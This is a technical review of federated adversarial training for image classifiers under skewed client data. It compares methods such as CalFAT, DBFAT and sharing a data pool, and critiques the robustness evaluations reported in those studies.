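The standard algorithm is federated averaging, or FedAvg. At the start of a round, the server sends the current weights to the clients. Each client trains the network on its own images for a set number of passes, called local epochs, and returns the new weights. The server then averages them in proportion to the amount of data behind each:

$$\theta^{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{|D_k|}{|D|}\,\theta_k^t$$

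Here θₖᵗ is the set of weights that client k returns in round t, |Dₖ| is the number of images it holds, and |D| is the total across clients. If a client with 300 images returns 0.2 for some weight and a client with 100 images returns 0.6, the server sets that weight to 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.3. Training usually takes dozens to hundreds of rounds. More local epochs per round reduce communication but also let the clients' weights move further apart.

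In federated adversarial training, each client runs PGD on its own images against its own copy of the network and trains on the results. The server averages the clients' networks as before. In *Adversarial training in communication constrained federated learning*, Shah, Dube and colleagues (2021) first checked that averaging works for adversarially trained networks. They adversarially trained two networks from the same starting weights on separate random subsets of CIFAR-10. The averaged network had a much lower loss over the whole training set than either one, on both unaltered and attacked images.

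Federated adversarial training lowers natural and robust accuracy only slightly when every client holds a random sample of the data. *FAT* (Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues, 2020), the first study to combine federated learning with adversarial training, divided CIFAR-10 equally among 51 clients and used adversarial images for half of each training batch. Natural accuracy was 70.29%, compared with 75.20% for centralised adversarial training, and robust accuracy was 35.59%, compared with 38.58%. With five clients, Shah and colleagues found a difference of at most half a percentage point on either measure. Both papers tested robustness only with PGD, a weaker attack than AutoAttack.

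### How simulations create skewed clients

Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) across clients when each client holds a random sample of the whole. Most non-IID simulations use label skew, in which clients hold different mixes of classes, although the cats at one client look like the cats at any other. Researchers create label skew by dividing a standard dataset in one of several ways:

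- With one class per client, each of ten clients might hold all the CIFAR-10 images of a single class.
- With two classes per client, each client has some basis for comparison, but only between those two classes.
- In a Dirichlet split, a program draws random shares for each class that add up to 100% and gives each client its share of the images. A number called the Dirichlet parameter controls how even the shares are.

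With five clients, each client's share of a class averages 20%. At a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, the standard deviation of that share is 33 percentage points, so one client often gets most of a class and others get almost none. The standard deviation falls to 6 points at a parameter of 10 and 2 points at 100. Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2021) note in *Ensemble Federated Adversarial Training with Non-IID data* that as the parameter approaches zero, five clients tend to hold only two classes each.

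Shah and colleagues used a fixed split instead. Each of their five CIFAR-10 clients held 92% of the images from two classes and 2% of the images from each of the other eight, so about 9,200 of its 10,000 images came from those two classes.

### Why skew lowers both accuracies

Suppose client A holds only images of cats and client B only images of dogs. A's network can reduce its loss almost to zero by always predicting "cat". No perturbation then changes its prediction, so A's attack finds no adversarial examples and the network learns nothing about the boundary between cats and dogs. The same happens at B if its network always predicts "dog".

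Milder skew also distorts the decision boundary, and adversarial training can make the distortion worse. If a single feature has mean −1 for cats and +1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1 for both, the best boundary for equal numbers of each is 0. If 90% of A's images are cats, ordinary training on A's data moves the boundary to 1.10, and A then misclassifies 54% of dogs. For an attack budget of 0.5, the formula of Dobriban and colleagues for unequal classes puts the boundary at 2.20 because, as in their example, the attack gives the class proportions more influence.

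| Client A's boundary | Unaltered dogs misclassified | Attacked dogs misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (balanced data) | 16% | 31% |
| 1.10 (90% cats, ordinary training) | 54% | 73% |
| 2.20 (90% cats, adversarial training) | 88% | 96% |

If B has the opposite mix, its boundary is at −2.20, and averaging the two classifiers returns the boundary to 0. This works because the classifier is linear and the clients are mirror images. In a network with several layers, averaging the weights does not average the outputs. For example, if a network multiplies its input by two weights in turn, and A learns 2 and 2 while B learns −2 and −2, both networks output four times the input. The averaged weights are 0 and 0, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input. Such an extreme conflict is unlikely because clients start each round from the same weights, but smaller conflicts build up during local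 training.

Shah and colleagues call this divergence model drift. They suggest that attacks add to it because each client's adversarial examples depend on its images and its current network, and become more specialised as local training continues. *Federated Adversarial Training with Transformers* (2022) reports that Zhu and colleagues also found that the attack step worsens the differences between clients, and linked this to the lower robust accuracy of federated adversarial training.

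To measure drift, Shah and colleagues compared the same layer in two clients' networks using a similarity score from 0 to 1. After 50 local epochs, the scores were generally lower with adversarial training than with ordinary training, especially in layers near the output. They were also lower after 50 epochs than after 20. A penalty on moving away from the other clients' weights gave more direct evidence about drift. With two clients and 20 local epochs, the penalty raised natural accuracy from 62.1% to 66.6% and robust accuracy from 27.5% to 33.5%. With five clients, it raised robust accuracy by 3.2 points but lowered natural accuracy by 0.5 points.

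In *CalFAT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured accuracy on individual classes. They gave five clients the same well-trained network and had each train it adversarially for one epoch on skewed CIFAR-10 data. With one existing method, the first client's network then recognised 96.6% of ships but no cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs or horses. Its natural accuracy over all ten classes was 18.8%.

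### Separating the two losses

An experiment can separate the accuracy lost to adversarial training from the accuracy lost to skewed data only if it runs both ordinary and adversarial training on both even and skewed splits. Shah and colleagues ran all four combinations on CIFAR-10. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) did the same in *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning*, with 100 clients and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. Cells with two figures give natural accuracy, then robust accuracy, in per cent. Ordinary training gave almost no robustness in any of these experiments.

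| Experiment | Ordinary, IID | Adversarial, IID | Ordinary, skewed | Adversarial, skewed | Attack in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues, Network-in-Network | 87 | 74.5 / 42 | 78.5 | 67 / 36 | PGD |
| Shah and colleagues, VGG-9 | 90 | 75 / 44 | 86 | 68.5 / 36 | PGD |
| Zhang and colleagues | 78.80 | 58.75 / 22.09 | 61.10 | 15.27 / 8.63 | AutoAttack |

For Network-in-Network, a small convolutional network, adversarial training on IID data lowered natural accuracy by 12.5 points and raised robust accuracy by 42 points. Skew in the data then lowered natural accuracy by another 7.5 points and robust accuracy by 6 points, so the loss from skew was not a trade-off between the two.

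It is less clear whether adversarial training makes skew more harmful. Shah and colleagues report a much larger drop in accuracy from skew under adversarial training, but their figures for natural accuracy are mixed. Skew lowered Network-in-Network's natural accuracy by 8.5 points under ordinary training and 7.5 under adversarial training, while VGG-9's fell by 4 and 6.5 points, respectively. On EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits, the adversarially trained network's natural accuracy stayed at 84% under skew, but its robust accuracy fell from 72% to 58%.

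Figures from Zhang and colleagues suggest a far stronger interaction, with skew lowering natural accuracy by 17.7 points under ordinary training and 43.5 under adversarial training. However, another table in their paper gives 46.84% natural accuracy for what appears to be the same adversarial training on skewed data, instead of the 15.27% used for the 43.5-point figure. Skew would then have lowered accuracy by only about 11 points, less than under ordinary training.

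Zizzo and colleagues tried a more realistic split, with 3,500 users who each had their own handwritten characters from 62 classes, and only three users training in each round. Training did not converge when adversarial examples made up half or all of each user's images from the start. It did converge when the share was 10% for the first 200 rounds and 80% afterwards, and the model reached 72.28% natural and 33.69% robust accuracy. Raising the share to 50% instead of 80% showed the usual trade-off, with higher natural accuracy (74.81%) but lower robust accuracy (27.68%).

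Centralised adversarial training on the same characters reached 82.11% natural and 37.21% robust accuracy, although it used a different optimiser. All these robust figures are too high, since a longer PGD attack with 40 restarts lowered them by a further 10–20%. Zizzo and colleagues could not explain why the drop was so large.

### Fewer local epochs as training proceeds

With one local epoch per round, Shah and colleagues' Network-in-Network needed about 800 rounds of adversarial training, compared with 300 rounds of ordinary training. More local epochs sped up the early rounds, but robust accuracy later fell. The researchers therefore started with many local epochs, reduced the number over time, and kept the penalty on drift. This method, FedDynAT, reached 66.8% natural and 35.9% robust accuracy after 100 rounds. Plain federated adversarial training reached 67.5% and 36% after 800 rounds,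 so FedDynAT reduced communication but did not recover the accuracy lost to skew.

### Calibrating the class scores

CalFAT, the method of Chen and colleagues, corrects each client's bias towards its common classes. During training, the client adds the logarithm of each class's local share to the network's score for that class:

$$-\log \text{softmax}_y\big(f(\tilde{x}) + \log \pi_i\big)$$

Here x̃ is the attacked image, f(x̃) is the network's class scores, y is the correct label, and πᵢ is the list of class shares at client i, with a small constant added to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.

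Suppose a client holds 90% cats and 10% dogs, and the network gives a dog picture equal scores for both classes. Ordinary training treats this as a 50% probability of "dog". The adjustment lowers that probability to 10%, so the loss is larger and the network has to raise the dog score by more. The adjustment is removed at test time, along with the advantage it gave cats. In the one-feature example, calibration would move client A's boundary from 2.20 back to 0.

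Chen and colleagues proved that as clients' data grow, their calibrated models converge to the same weights if each class looks the same at every client and the model can represent the true distribution. Calibration does not give a client images of a class it lacks.

The CalFAT experiments used five clients, a small convolutional network and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1. The baseline is federated adversarial training with PGD. Each table cell gives natural accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent.

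| Dataset | Baseline | CalFAT |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.96 / 22.47 | 64.69 / 22.91 |
| CIFAR-100 | 33.96 / 10.87 | 44.57 / 11.49 |
| SVHN | 19.55 / 13.64 | 84.15 / 32.57 |
| ImageNet, 12 classes | 30.87 / 11.34 | 49.89 / 12.30 |

On CIFAR-10, calibration raised natural accuracy by 17.7 points and robust accuracy by 0.4 points. The robust gain appeared larger under 20-step PGD, at 4.4 points. On SVHN, the baseline learned little, and the best competing method reached 58.41% natural accuracy and 31.63% robust accuracy.

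Results on IID data support the explanation. When every client has the same class shares, the adjustment adds the same amount to every score and should change nothing. CalFAT's natural accuracy on IID data was 74.23%, almost the same as the 74.29% of federated TRADES. Skew lowered natural accuracy by 28.9 points for federated TRADES but only 9.5 for CalFAT. It lowered robust accuracy under PGD by 15.4 and 13.6 points, respectively. Calibration therefore prevented most of the loss in natural accuracy but little of the loss in robust accuracy.

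Even the small gain in robust accuracy is doubtful. For Dirichlet parameters of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.3, two tables in the paper give the same accuracy for CalFAT on natural images and under PGD, but their AutoAttack figures differ by 3 to 5 points. If the lower figures are correct, CalFAT is less robust than the baseline at all three settings.

Its natural accuracy also fell as the number of clients grew, to 60.26% with 20 clients, 49.86% with 50 and 40.69% with 100. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 15.41%, 13.22% and 12.51% respectively. The baseline did worse on both measures at each client count.

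### Reweighting with global regularisation

In local training, DBFAT, the method of Zhang and colleagues, gives more weight to images near the decision boundary and uses the averaged network from the server as a guide. To estimate an image's distance from the boundary, the client counts the PGD steps needed to make the network misclassify it. The image's weight is one minus its share of all the steps in the batch. In a batch of three images that need 1, 3 and 6 steps, the weights are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4.

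The second change penalizes the local network when its output for an attacked image differs from the global network's output for the original. The global network has learned from every client's classes, so it can pass on information about classes that are rare in the local data.

On skewed CIFAR-10, DBFAT reached 52.24% natural accuracy and 21.20% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 46.30% and 17.85% for federated TRADES. DBFAT also beat TRADES on IID data, by 3.6 points of natural accuracy and 3.4 of robust accuracy. Much of its advantage therefore comes from better adversarial training in general. DBFAT's natural accuracy was still 20 points lower on skewed data than on IID data.

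Removing the reweighting lowered natural accuracy by 3.7 points and average robust accuracy under four weaker attacks by 1.9 points. Removing the global penalty lowered natural accuracy by 1.1 points and robust accuracy by 1.0. The larger effect of reweighting is surprising, because the published formula hardly changes the weights in a normal-sized batch. In a batch of 50 images that need five steps on average, an image that needs one step has a weight of 0.996 and an image that needs ten has a weight of 0.96.

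### Sharing batch-normalisation statistics

Some clients cannot do the extra computation that adversarial training needs. *Federated Robustness Propagation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2021) proposed FedRBN, a method that transfers robustness to them from clients that can. It uses batch normalisation layers, which subtract a stored mean from their inputs and divide the result by a stored standard deviation. Attacked images shift these statistics, so each client keeps one set for unaltered images and another for attacked ones.

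A client without adversarial training has no attacked images, so it can't compute the second set of statistics. Instead, it averages the other clients' sets, giving more weight to clients whose statistics for unaltered images resemble its own. It then trains its remaining network weights on unaltered images with both sets of statistics. No images leave any client, and the borrowed statistics are a tiny part of the network.

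Hong and colleagues divided five kinds of digit images among 50 users, who differed in the style of their images but not in their mix of classes. When only 20% of the users trained adversarially, robust accuracy was about 6 points below the 62% that the best existing method reached when all users did. Under label skew, where the mix of classes differs between users, Chen and colleagues measured 47.80% natural and 21.33% robust accuracy for FedRBN on CIFAR-10, about the same as their baseline.

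In *RobQFL*, El Maouaki, Innan and colleagues (2025) also trained only some clients adversarially, in a small simulation of quantum circuits that classified 8-by-8-pixel images. Training 20–50% of the clients this way raised accuracy under mild attacks by about 15 points and lowered natural accuracy by less than 2 points. Robustness was about half as high when nearly every client held images from a single class.

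### Pretrained networks and transferred attacks

*Lorica* (Qi, Xue and colleagues, 2025) starts from vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet. Clients train small added matrices, as in LoRA, and send only these to the server. Each client keeps its own final layer, which can fit its mix of classes. After adversarial training, each client retrains a few selected layers on unaltered images to recover natural accuracy.

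On CIFAR-10, split among 15 clients with mild skew (Dirichlet parameter 10), Lorica averaged 60.83% natural accuracy and 57.52% accuracy under PGD, compared with 53.56% and 44.94% for DBFAT. But raising the strength setting of the training attack from 5 to 15 still lowered natural accuracy by 4.5 points while increasing robust accuracy by the same amount.

Lorica's reported robust accuracy may be unreliable. Qi and colleagues did not use AutoAttack, and on CIFAR-100 one of their baselines scored 12.45% on unaltered images but 25.27% under PGD. Robust accuracy cannot exceed natural accuracy, so the test overstates robustness for at least that baseline.

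In *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) studied a different threat, in which a malicious client computes perturbations on its own network and uses them against another client. They proved an upper bound on how differently the two networks' losses respond to such a perturbation. The bound is smaller when the clients have similar mixes of classes in their data, so attacks should transfer better between such clients.

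Their defence adds a filter to adversarial training. The filter uses singular value decomposition to split each image into components and learns to weaken those that attacks exploit. A penalty also keeps local weights close to the global ones. For CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, the table gives percentage accuracy on natural images, then under one of the four transferred attacks.

| Network and split | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | With the filter |
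|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11, IID | 94.49 / below 1 | 93.53 / 84.22 | 92.62 / 85.39 |
| VGG11, skewed | 87.01 / below 1 | 86.14 / 49.00 | 83.56 / 53.59 |
| WideResNet-28-10, IID | 88.67 / below 1 | 85.97 / 80.94 | 86.40 / 82.98 |
| WideResNet-28-10, skewed | 75.56 / below 1 | 74.50 / 47.38 | 77.49 / 56.45 |

The filter raised robustness but lowered natural accuracy with VGG11, while with WideResNet-28-10 it raised both natural accuracy and robustness, by 3.0 and 9.1 points respectively on skewed data.

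Adversarial training itself lowered natural accuracy by only 1 to 3 points here, far less than in the other federated experiments. Half of the training loss came from unaltered images, which probably helped. The accuracies under attack are not comparable with AutoAttack results, because transferred perturbations are much easier to resist.

Even under these weaker attacks, the adversarially trained VGG11's accuracy was 35 points lower on the skewed split than on the IID split, while its natural accuracy was 7 points lower. Skew may not explain the whole difference, because Xiong and colleagues used one local epoch per round for IID data and three for skewed data.

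## Federated simulations with shared data

Calibration, reweighting and similar methods change how clients train but not the data they train on, so they cannot give a client examples of a class it lacks. A more direct remedy is to give every client some images of every class. In centralised training, extra images raised both natural and robust accuracy, and extra class-balanced images might do the same for clients with skewed data.

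### A balanced pool for ordinary training

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*, proposed this remedy for ordinary federated learning. They began by measuring how far each client's mix of classes is from the overall mix:

$$D_k = \sum_i |p_k(i) - p(i)|$$

Here p_k(i) is the share of class i at client k, and p(i) is its share in the whole dataset. They call this the earth mover's distance. A client that holds a single CIFAR-10 class has 100% of its images in that class instead of 10%, and 0% instead of 10% in each of the other nine, so its distance is 0.9 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.8. A client with equal numbers of images from two classes has a distance of 1.6.

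Zhao and colleagues proved an upper limit on how far the averaged weights can differ from those centralised training would produce. The limit rises with the learning rate, the number of local steps between averages, and the distance between each client's class distribution and the overall one. They then trained a small convolutional network on ten clients at several levels of class skew.

| Distance from the overall class mix | Natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
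|---|---|
| 0 | 80.99% |
| 0.72 | 80.17% |
| 1.08 | 78.17% |
| 1.44 | 73.79% |
| 1.62 | 69.05% |
| 1.764 | 54.38% |
| 1.8 | 43.96% |

Most of the loss occurs at the largest distances. Reducing the distance by a tenth, from 1.8 to 1.62, recovers 25 of the 37 lost points. Adding s balanced images to a client's n private ones multiplies its distance by n/(n + s), so a client with 4,000 images of one class needs about 444 shared images to achieve this reduction.

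Zhao and colleagues divided 40,000 images among ten clients, each holding a single class, and drew a shared pool from the other 10,000. Giving every client a pool of 4,000 images raised accuracy from 44% to 74.12%, and the largest pool raised it to 78.72%. When clients started from a network already trained on the 4,000-image pool, giving them half of the pool worked almost as well as giving them all of it.

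Zhao and colleagues describe that last version as sharing 5% of the data, because 2,000 images are 5% of the 40,000 that the clients hold in total. But each client has only 4,000 images of its own, so the shared images make up a third of its training set. The starting network, trained on the pool alone, was already about 60% accurate, so the clients' private images added only about 13 points.

### Adding the pool to adversarial training

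Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Machine Learning Robustness via Adversarial Training*, combined the shared pool with federated adversarial training. They extended the work in *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025), which varies the amount of sharing. Both papers simulate five or ten clients on CIFAR-10 with a modified ResNet-18, which has a smaller first filter and less down-sampling than the standard design. The procedure is as follows:

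1. The program picks 1,000 training images of each class at random for the pool. It divides the other 40,000 among the clients, who each get one or two classes.
2. It draws a class-balanced fraction α of the pool and gives a copy to every client.
3. In each round, every client downloads the global network and attacks its private and shared images with seven steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255. It also makes noisy copies by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1.
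4. The client trains on these images with softened labels, which assign 95.5% to the correct class and 0.5% to each of the others.
5. The server combines the clients' weights by federated averaging.

With ten clients, each has 4,000 private images, and half the shared pool adds 5,000 more. Shared images then make up 56% of a client's training data, although Dang and colleagues call the shared portion small. A two-class client's distance from the overall class distribution falls from 1.6 to 0.71, a level at which Zhao and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy from skew.

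The pool also has far more influence than its size suggests. Every shared image appears at all ten clients, while each private image appears at only one. The 5,000 shared images make up 11% of the distinct training images but 56% of the images the clients process.

The table gives accuracies in per cent for 100 rounds of federated training, with the centralised network for comparison. "Shared" means that each client received half the pool. The one-class clients trained for one local epoch per round, and the others for three.

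| Training | Natural | FGSM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten clients, one class each | 10.97 | 1.61 | 11 | 11 | 12 |
| The same, shared | 67.42 | 41.18 | 48 | 53 | 47 |
| Ten clients, two classes each | 57.82 | 54 | 59 | 57 | 62 |
| The same, shared | 85.04 | 63.97 | 67 | 72 | 71 |
| Ten clients, IID | 66.23 | 51.51 | 77 | 76 | 76 |
| Five clients, IID | 80.76 | 63.07 | 71 | 81 | 79 |
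| Centralised | 78.65 | 65.41 | about 72 | 81 | 83 |

Without data sharing, the network trained on one-class clients was barely better than guessing. Sharing raised its natural accuracy by 56.5 points and its accuracy under FGSM by 39.6 points. For two-class clients, the gains were 27.2 and 10.0 points. In both cases, natural accuracy and accuracy under every attack rose, so sharing did not improve one at the expense of the other.

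### How much of the pool clients need

The 2025 extension varies the shared fraction for five clients that each hold two classes, and trains for 50 rounds with three local epochs per round. Each client has about 8,000 private images, and the table also lists the proportion of each client's training set that comes from the shared pool. Robust accuracy is measured under FGSM.

| Fraction of the pool shared | Shared images per client | Share of the client's training set | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
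|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% | 26.67% | 24.54% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 11% | 62.40% | 50.92% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 20% | 67.93% | 51.14% |
| 30% | 3,000 | 27% | 67.23% | 51.99% |
| 40% | 4,000 | 33% | 70.09% | 54.79% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 38% | 69.91% | 54.13% |
| 60% | 6,000 | 43% | 71.05% | 55.54% |
| 70% | 7,000 | 47% | 70.33% | 55.99% |
| 80% | 8,000 | 50% | 75.29% | 51.51% |
| 90% | 9,000 | 53% | 73.31% | 56.64% |
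| 100% | 10,000 | 56% | 73.77% | 56.16% |

The first 1,000 shared images raised natural accuracy by 35.7 points and robust accuracy by 26.4. They added only 2.5% more distinct images to the training data, so the improvement must come mainly from better class balance. The large initial gain matches the results of Zhao and colleagues, where slightly reducing extreme skew recovered most of the lost accuracy.

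Later gains are harder to attribute to better class balance, because sharing the whole pool also gives each client 18,000 training images instead of 8,000, so it makes more than twice as many weight updates per round. Sharing also adds 10,000 photographs to training that would otherwise go unused. The extension has no control experiment that divides those photographs among the clients by class, which would add the same data without improving the balance.

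Natural accuracy rises by 5.0 points and robust accuracy falls by 4.5 between 70% and 80%, which looks like a trade-off. At 90%, however, natural accuracy falls by 2.0 points and robust accuracy rises by 5.1. The method gives no reason to expect a reversal at 80%, and each row appears to be a single run.

The extension reports two centralised setups twice, with apparently identical settings, which indicates how much such runs can vary. Between the two reports, natural accuracy differs by 1.6 points for one setup and 1.0 for the other, while robust accuracy differs by 2.6 and 5.3 points. Federated runs may vary even more, since Chen and colleagues found that accuracy under skew oscillates strongly from round to round for most methods. The fall in robust accuracy at 80% could therefore be chance. It could also be a copying error, because 51.51% is exactly the robust accuracy reported for ten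 IID clients.

The same variation makes it doubtful that sharing more than 40% of the pool helps much. As the shared portion grows from 40% to 100%, natural accuracy rises by 3.7 points and robust accuracy by only 1.4.

Dang and colleagues also fitted a logarithmic curve to each accuracy so that others could predict the effect of a new sharing percentage. As printed, the curve for natural accuracy is 0.1558 ln(x) + 0.414, where x is supposed to be the percentage shared, but this predicts an accuracy of 113% at x = 100. The curve fits the data only if x is the row's position in the table, from 1 to 11.

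### Recovered accuracy or a new frontier

The fairest baseline for the sweep is five IID clients, which reached 80.76% natural and 63.07% robust accuracy after 100 rounds. The extension's introduction instead compares the five skewed clients with ten IID clients, whose accuracies were much lower. Relative to the five IID clients, sharing 10% of the pool recovered about two thirds of the loss in each accuracy. Sharing 90% recovered 86% of the lost natural accuracy and 83% of the lost robust accuracy. Some of the remaining gap may come from stopping the sweep's runs after 50 rounds instead of 100.

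None of the networks in the sweep matched the five-client IID network or the centralised one on either measure, so the gains recovered only part of the lost accuracy. In principle, clients could recover most of it without sharing any images by averaging their weights after every training step. Each average would be nearly the same as one centralised step on their combined data, but clients would have to send weights far more often.

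For a fixed number of communication rounds, sharing data probably makes better combinations of natural and robust accuracy achievable. It cannot improve on the best combinations achievable by centralised training on the same photographs, because these simulations ran in a single program with access to all 50,000 images. Someone training centrally could run the same procedure and get the same network.

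### The 85.04% result

That argument also applies to the network with 85.04% natural accuracy. It was trained on ten skewed clients and scored 18.8 points higher than the network trained on ten IID clients and 6.4 points higher than the centralised network, although it used 5,000 fewer distinct photographs. If the figure is correct, both baselines must have been well short of the best achievable trade-off.

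The ten-client IID baseline looks too low. Its natural accuracy is 14.5 points below that of five IID clients, whereas Zizzo and colleagues lost only 4.9 points when they divided the data among 51 clients instead of training centrally. Less local training may be part of the reason. An IID client has 5,000 images, while a client with half the pool has 9,000 and so makes 80% more weight updates per round. When Dang and colleagues raised local epochs from one to three in later experiments with milder skew, natural accuracy rose by 9.2 points with five clients and 5.0 with ten.

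Local training cannot fully explain the IID run's result, and something else probably went wrong in that run. The one-class clients with shared data trained for only one epoch per round, so they made fewer updates than the ten IID clients, yet they reached 67.42% natural accuracy, compared with 66.23% for the IID clients.

The centralised baseline was also unsettled. In the extension, Dang and colleagues tried eleven activation functions, which a network applies to each neuron's output. With a fixed learning rate, replacing the usual ReLU with CeLU raised natural accuracy from 77.08% to 82.61% and lowered robust accuracy from 67.96% to 42.02%. With a decreasing learning rate, the same replacement lowered natural accuracy by 3.1 points and raised robust accuracy by 7.0 points. The two papers also list the same results under opposite learning-rate schedules. For example, the first lists 65.41%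 robust accuracy under a decreasing rate, while the second lists it under a fixed rate.

The 85.04% network has 6.4 points more natural accuracy than the centralised network in the table and 1.4 points less accuracy under FGSM. A different learning rate could produce a similar difference without any data sharing. The 85.04% result also needs repeating, because the closest run in the sweep, with five clients and half the pool, reached only 69.91%.

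### Problems with the robustness tests

The sweep measures robustness only with FGSM. Because one-step attacks overstate robustness, its robust accuracies are loose upper bounds even before any other problem.

A larger problem is that Dang and colleagues add Gaussian noise to each test image after the attack has computed its perturbation, in order to disrupt the perturbation. A typical noise value is about 25/255, three times the largest change the attacker may make. The attacks do not account for this noise, although an attacker who knew about it could average over many random draws.

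In the centralised experiments, the network without noise had 78.17% natural accuracy and 47.05% accuracy under FGSM. With noise in both training and testing, natural accuracy was 78.65% and accuracy under FGSM was 65.41%. Because Dang and colleagues added noise to both at once, the results don't show how much of the 18-point gain under FGSM is real robustness and how much comes from the noise disrupting the attack.

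Several results are impossible if every test used the same images and the attacks worked properly. The ten-client IID network is 66.23% accurate on natural images but 77% accurate under PGD, and a working attack should never raise accuracy, because the attacker can leave an image unchanged. Accuracy was also higher under PGD than under FGSM in all ten federated experiments that used both, although a working iterative attack should lower accuracy at least as much as FGSM does.

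Almost all the results for PGD, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner are whole percentages, which suggests tests on as few as 100 images. With so few images, chance alone could move a result by about 5 points, but a gap of 11 points would be unusual.

DeepFool has no perturbation budget, so it should make any network misclassify almost every image. The centralised network's 83% accuracy under DeepFool probably means the noise pushed most images back across the decision boundary they had only just crossed. The Carlini–Wagner attack ran for only ten steps, which may be too few to succeed.

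Dang and colleagues report 99.26% natural accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set for their ResNet-18 after ordinary training from scratch, while the much larger WideResNet-28-10 on RobustBench reaches 94.78%. The 99.26% looks like accuracy measured on training images, and the 85.04% might have been measured on them too.

Despite these problems, the main finding about natural accuracy is credible. The gains from the first shared images are very large, are measured without an attack, and agree with what Zhao and colleagues found in ordinary training. Robust accuracy very probably rose as well when clients had one class each or when only five clients took part, because without sharing it could not have exceeded the natural accuracies of 10.97% and 26.67%. The size of that rise is unknown, and an evaluation with AutoAttack and no added noise could give a very different estimate. For ten clients with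 two classes each, the reported robust gain of 10 points is small enough to be an artefact of the tests.

### The comparison with CalFAT

Dang and colleagues conclude that sharing data beats CalFAT, which calibrates each client's class scores. With five clients, 150 rounds and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, they report natural accuracies of 68.52% with sharing and 64.69% with CalFAT. For robust accuracy under FGSM, they report 35.02% with CalFAT, but their figure for sharing is 50.17% in the text and 54.66% in the table.

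The lower figure, 50.17%, is probably correct, because the text describes the advantage as 43.3%, and 50.17 is 43.3% larger than 35.02. The 54.66% figure also appears in another table, for a run with milder skew and more local epochs, so it may have been copied from there.

The comparison is unfair with either figure. CalFAT's clients had no shared images, and its accuracies are within 0.01 points of those that Chen and colleagues published for a small convolutional network, whereas Dang and colleagues used a ResNet-18. When Chen and colleagues tested CalFAT with a ResNet-18, it had 76.73% natural accuracy and 47.85% robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD.

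| Method | Network | Shared images | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalFAT | Small convolutional network | None | 64.69% | 35.03% | FGSM |
| CalFAT | ResNet-18 | None | 76.73% | 47.85% | PGD, 20 steps |
| Dang and colleagues | Modified ResNet-18 | Yes | 68.52% | 50.17% or 54.66% | FGSM, with noise added |

With similar networks, CalFAT, which shares no images, has 8.2 points more natural accuracy than training with shared images. Its robust accuracy is only 2.3 points below the more likely figure for sharing, even though it was tested against a stronger attack and without the benefit of noise. CalFAT's robustness may be overstated, since the small network's accuracy fell from 31.12% under PGD to 22.91% under AutoAttack. Even so, the evidence does not support the claim that sharing is better, and on natural accuracy it favors training without sharing.

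The two methods are compatible, since calibration corrects for classes that are rare at a client and sharing supplies examples of classes that are absent. A useful experiment would test each method alone and both together, using the same network and the same pool.

### The privacy cost

Clients lose more privacy if the shared pool comes from their own data than if it comes from a separate dataset. Zhao and colleagues assume a separate dataset and therefore regard it as not sensitive. Dang and colleagues also set the pool aside before dividing the data in their simulations. Yet the first paper describes clients as contributing private images, and the conclusion of the extension states that all clients must share some of their own data, which would require a hospital to release some of its own images.

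If the clients supplied the pool, 10,000 of the 50,000 training images, or one in five, would leave their owners. All the other clients would receive the images that the program selects from the pool. The smallest amount in the sweep is far less intrusive because it takes only 1,000 images, or 2% of the total, and it still recovers about two thirds of both losses.

A separate public dataset avoids this disclosure but may be hard to find. *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data* (2021), a survey, notes that the server does not know how classes are distributed among the clients, so it cannot easily assemble a pool with the right balance. The survey reports that data sharing outperforms most other methods for skewed data, but argues that sending part of a global dataset to each client violates the privacy requirement that motivates federated learning. This objection is convincing when the images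 come from other clients, but it is much weaker when they are already public.

The simulated pool is also unrealistically good because its images come from CIFAR-10 and so match the clients' images in subject, style and labelling. *FedFMC* (2020) warns that legal, social and technical barriers often prevent anyone from collecting data that represent all devices. A pool that represents some clients better than others could make the model unfair to the rest. Sharing a pool could also make data poisoning easier, because a corrupted image in it reaches every client's training set.

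*LoAdaBoost* (2018), which presents a method for training on intensive-care records, uses data sharing as its baseline for clients with skewed data. It describes a trade-off between accuracy and decentralisation, since a larger shared pool improves predictions but makes the learning less decentralised. This is separate from the trade-off between natural and robust accuracy, both of which improve in the sweep when clients give up some decentralisation.

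Keeping all images local does not guarantee privacy either. Dang and colleagues cite evidence that attackers can extract a lot of information about local training data from a federated model. They leave the effect of adversarial training on such leaks to future work.

### Synthetic images in place of a pool

A generator could supply balanced images without clients sharing their photographs. Centralised adversarial training benefits greatly from generated images, but the generators used there were trained on the full CIFAR-10 training set, and no single client in a federation has a comparable dataset.

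*Federated Learning for Diffusion Models* (2025) avoids this by having each client train a diffusion model on its own images and upload it before federated training begins. The server uses these models to generate an auxiliary dataset that approximates the overall distribution. After each round of averaging, it trains the global model further on that dataset. To reduce computation, another version does this only once, when it detects that learning has slowed. The clients never receive the generated images, so the correction happens at the server instead of in local training. The paper trains diffusion models without attacks, so it does not measure robust accuracy.

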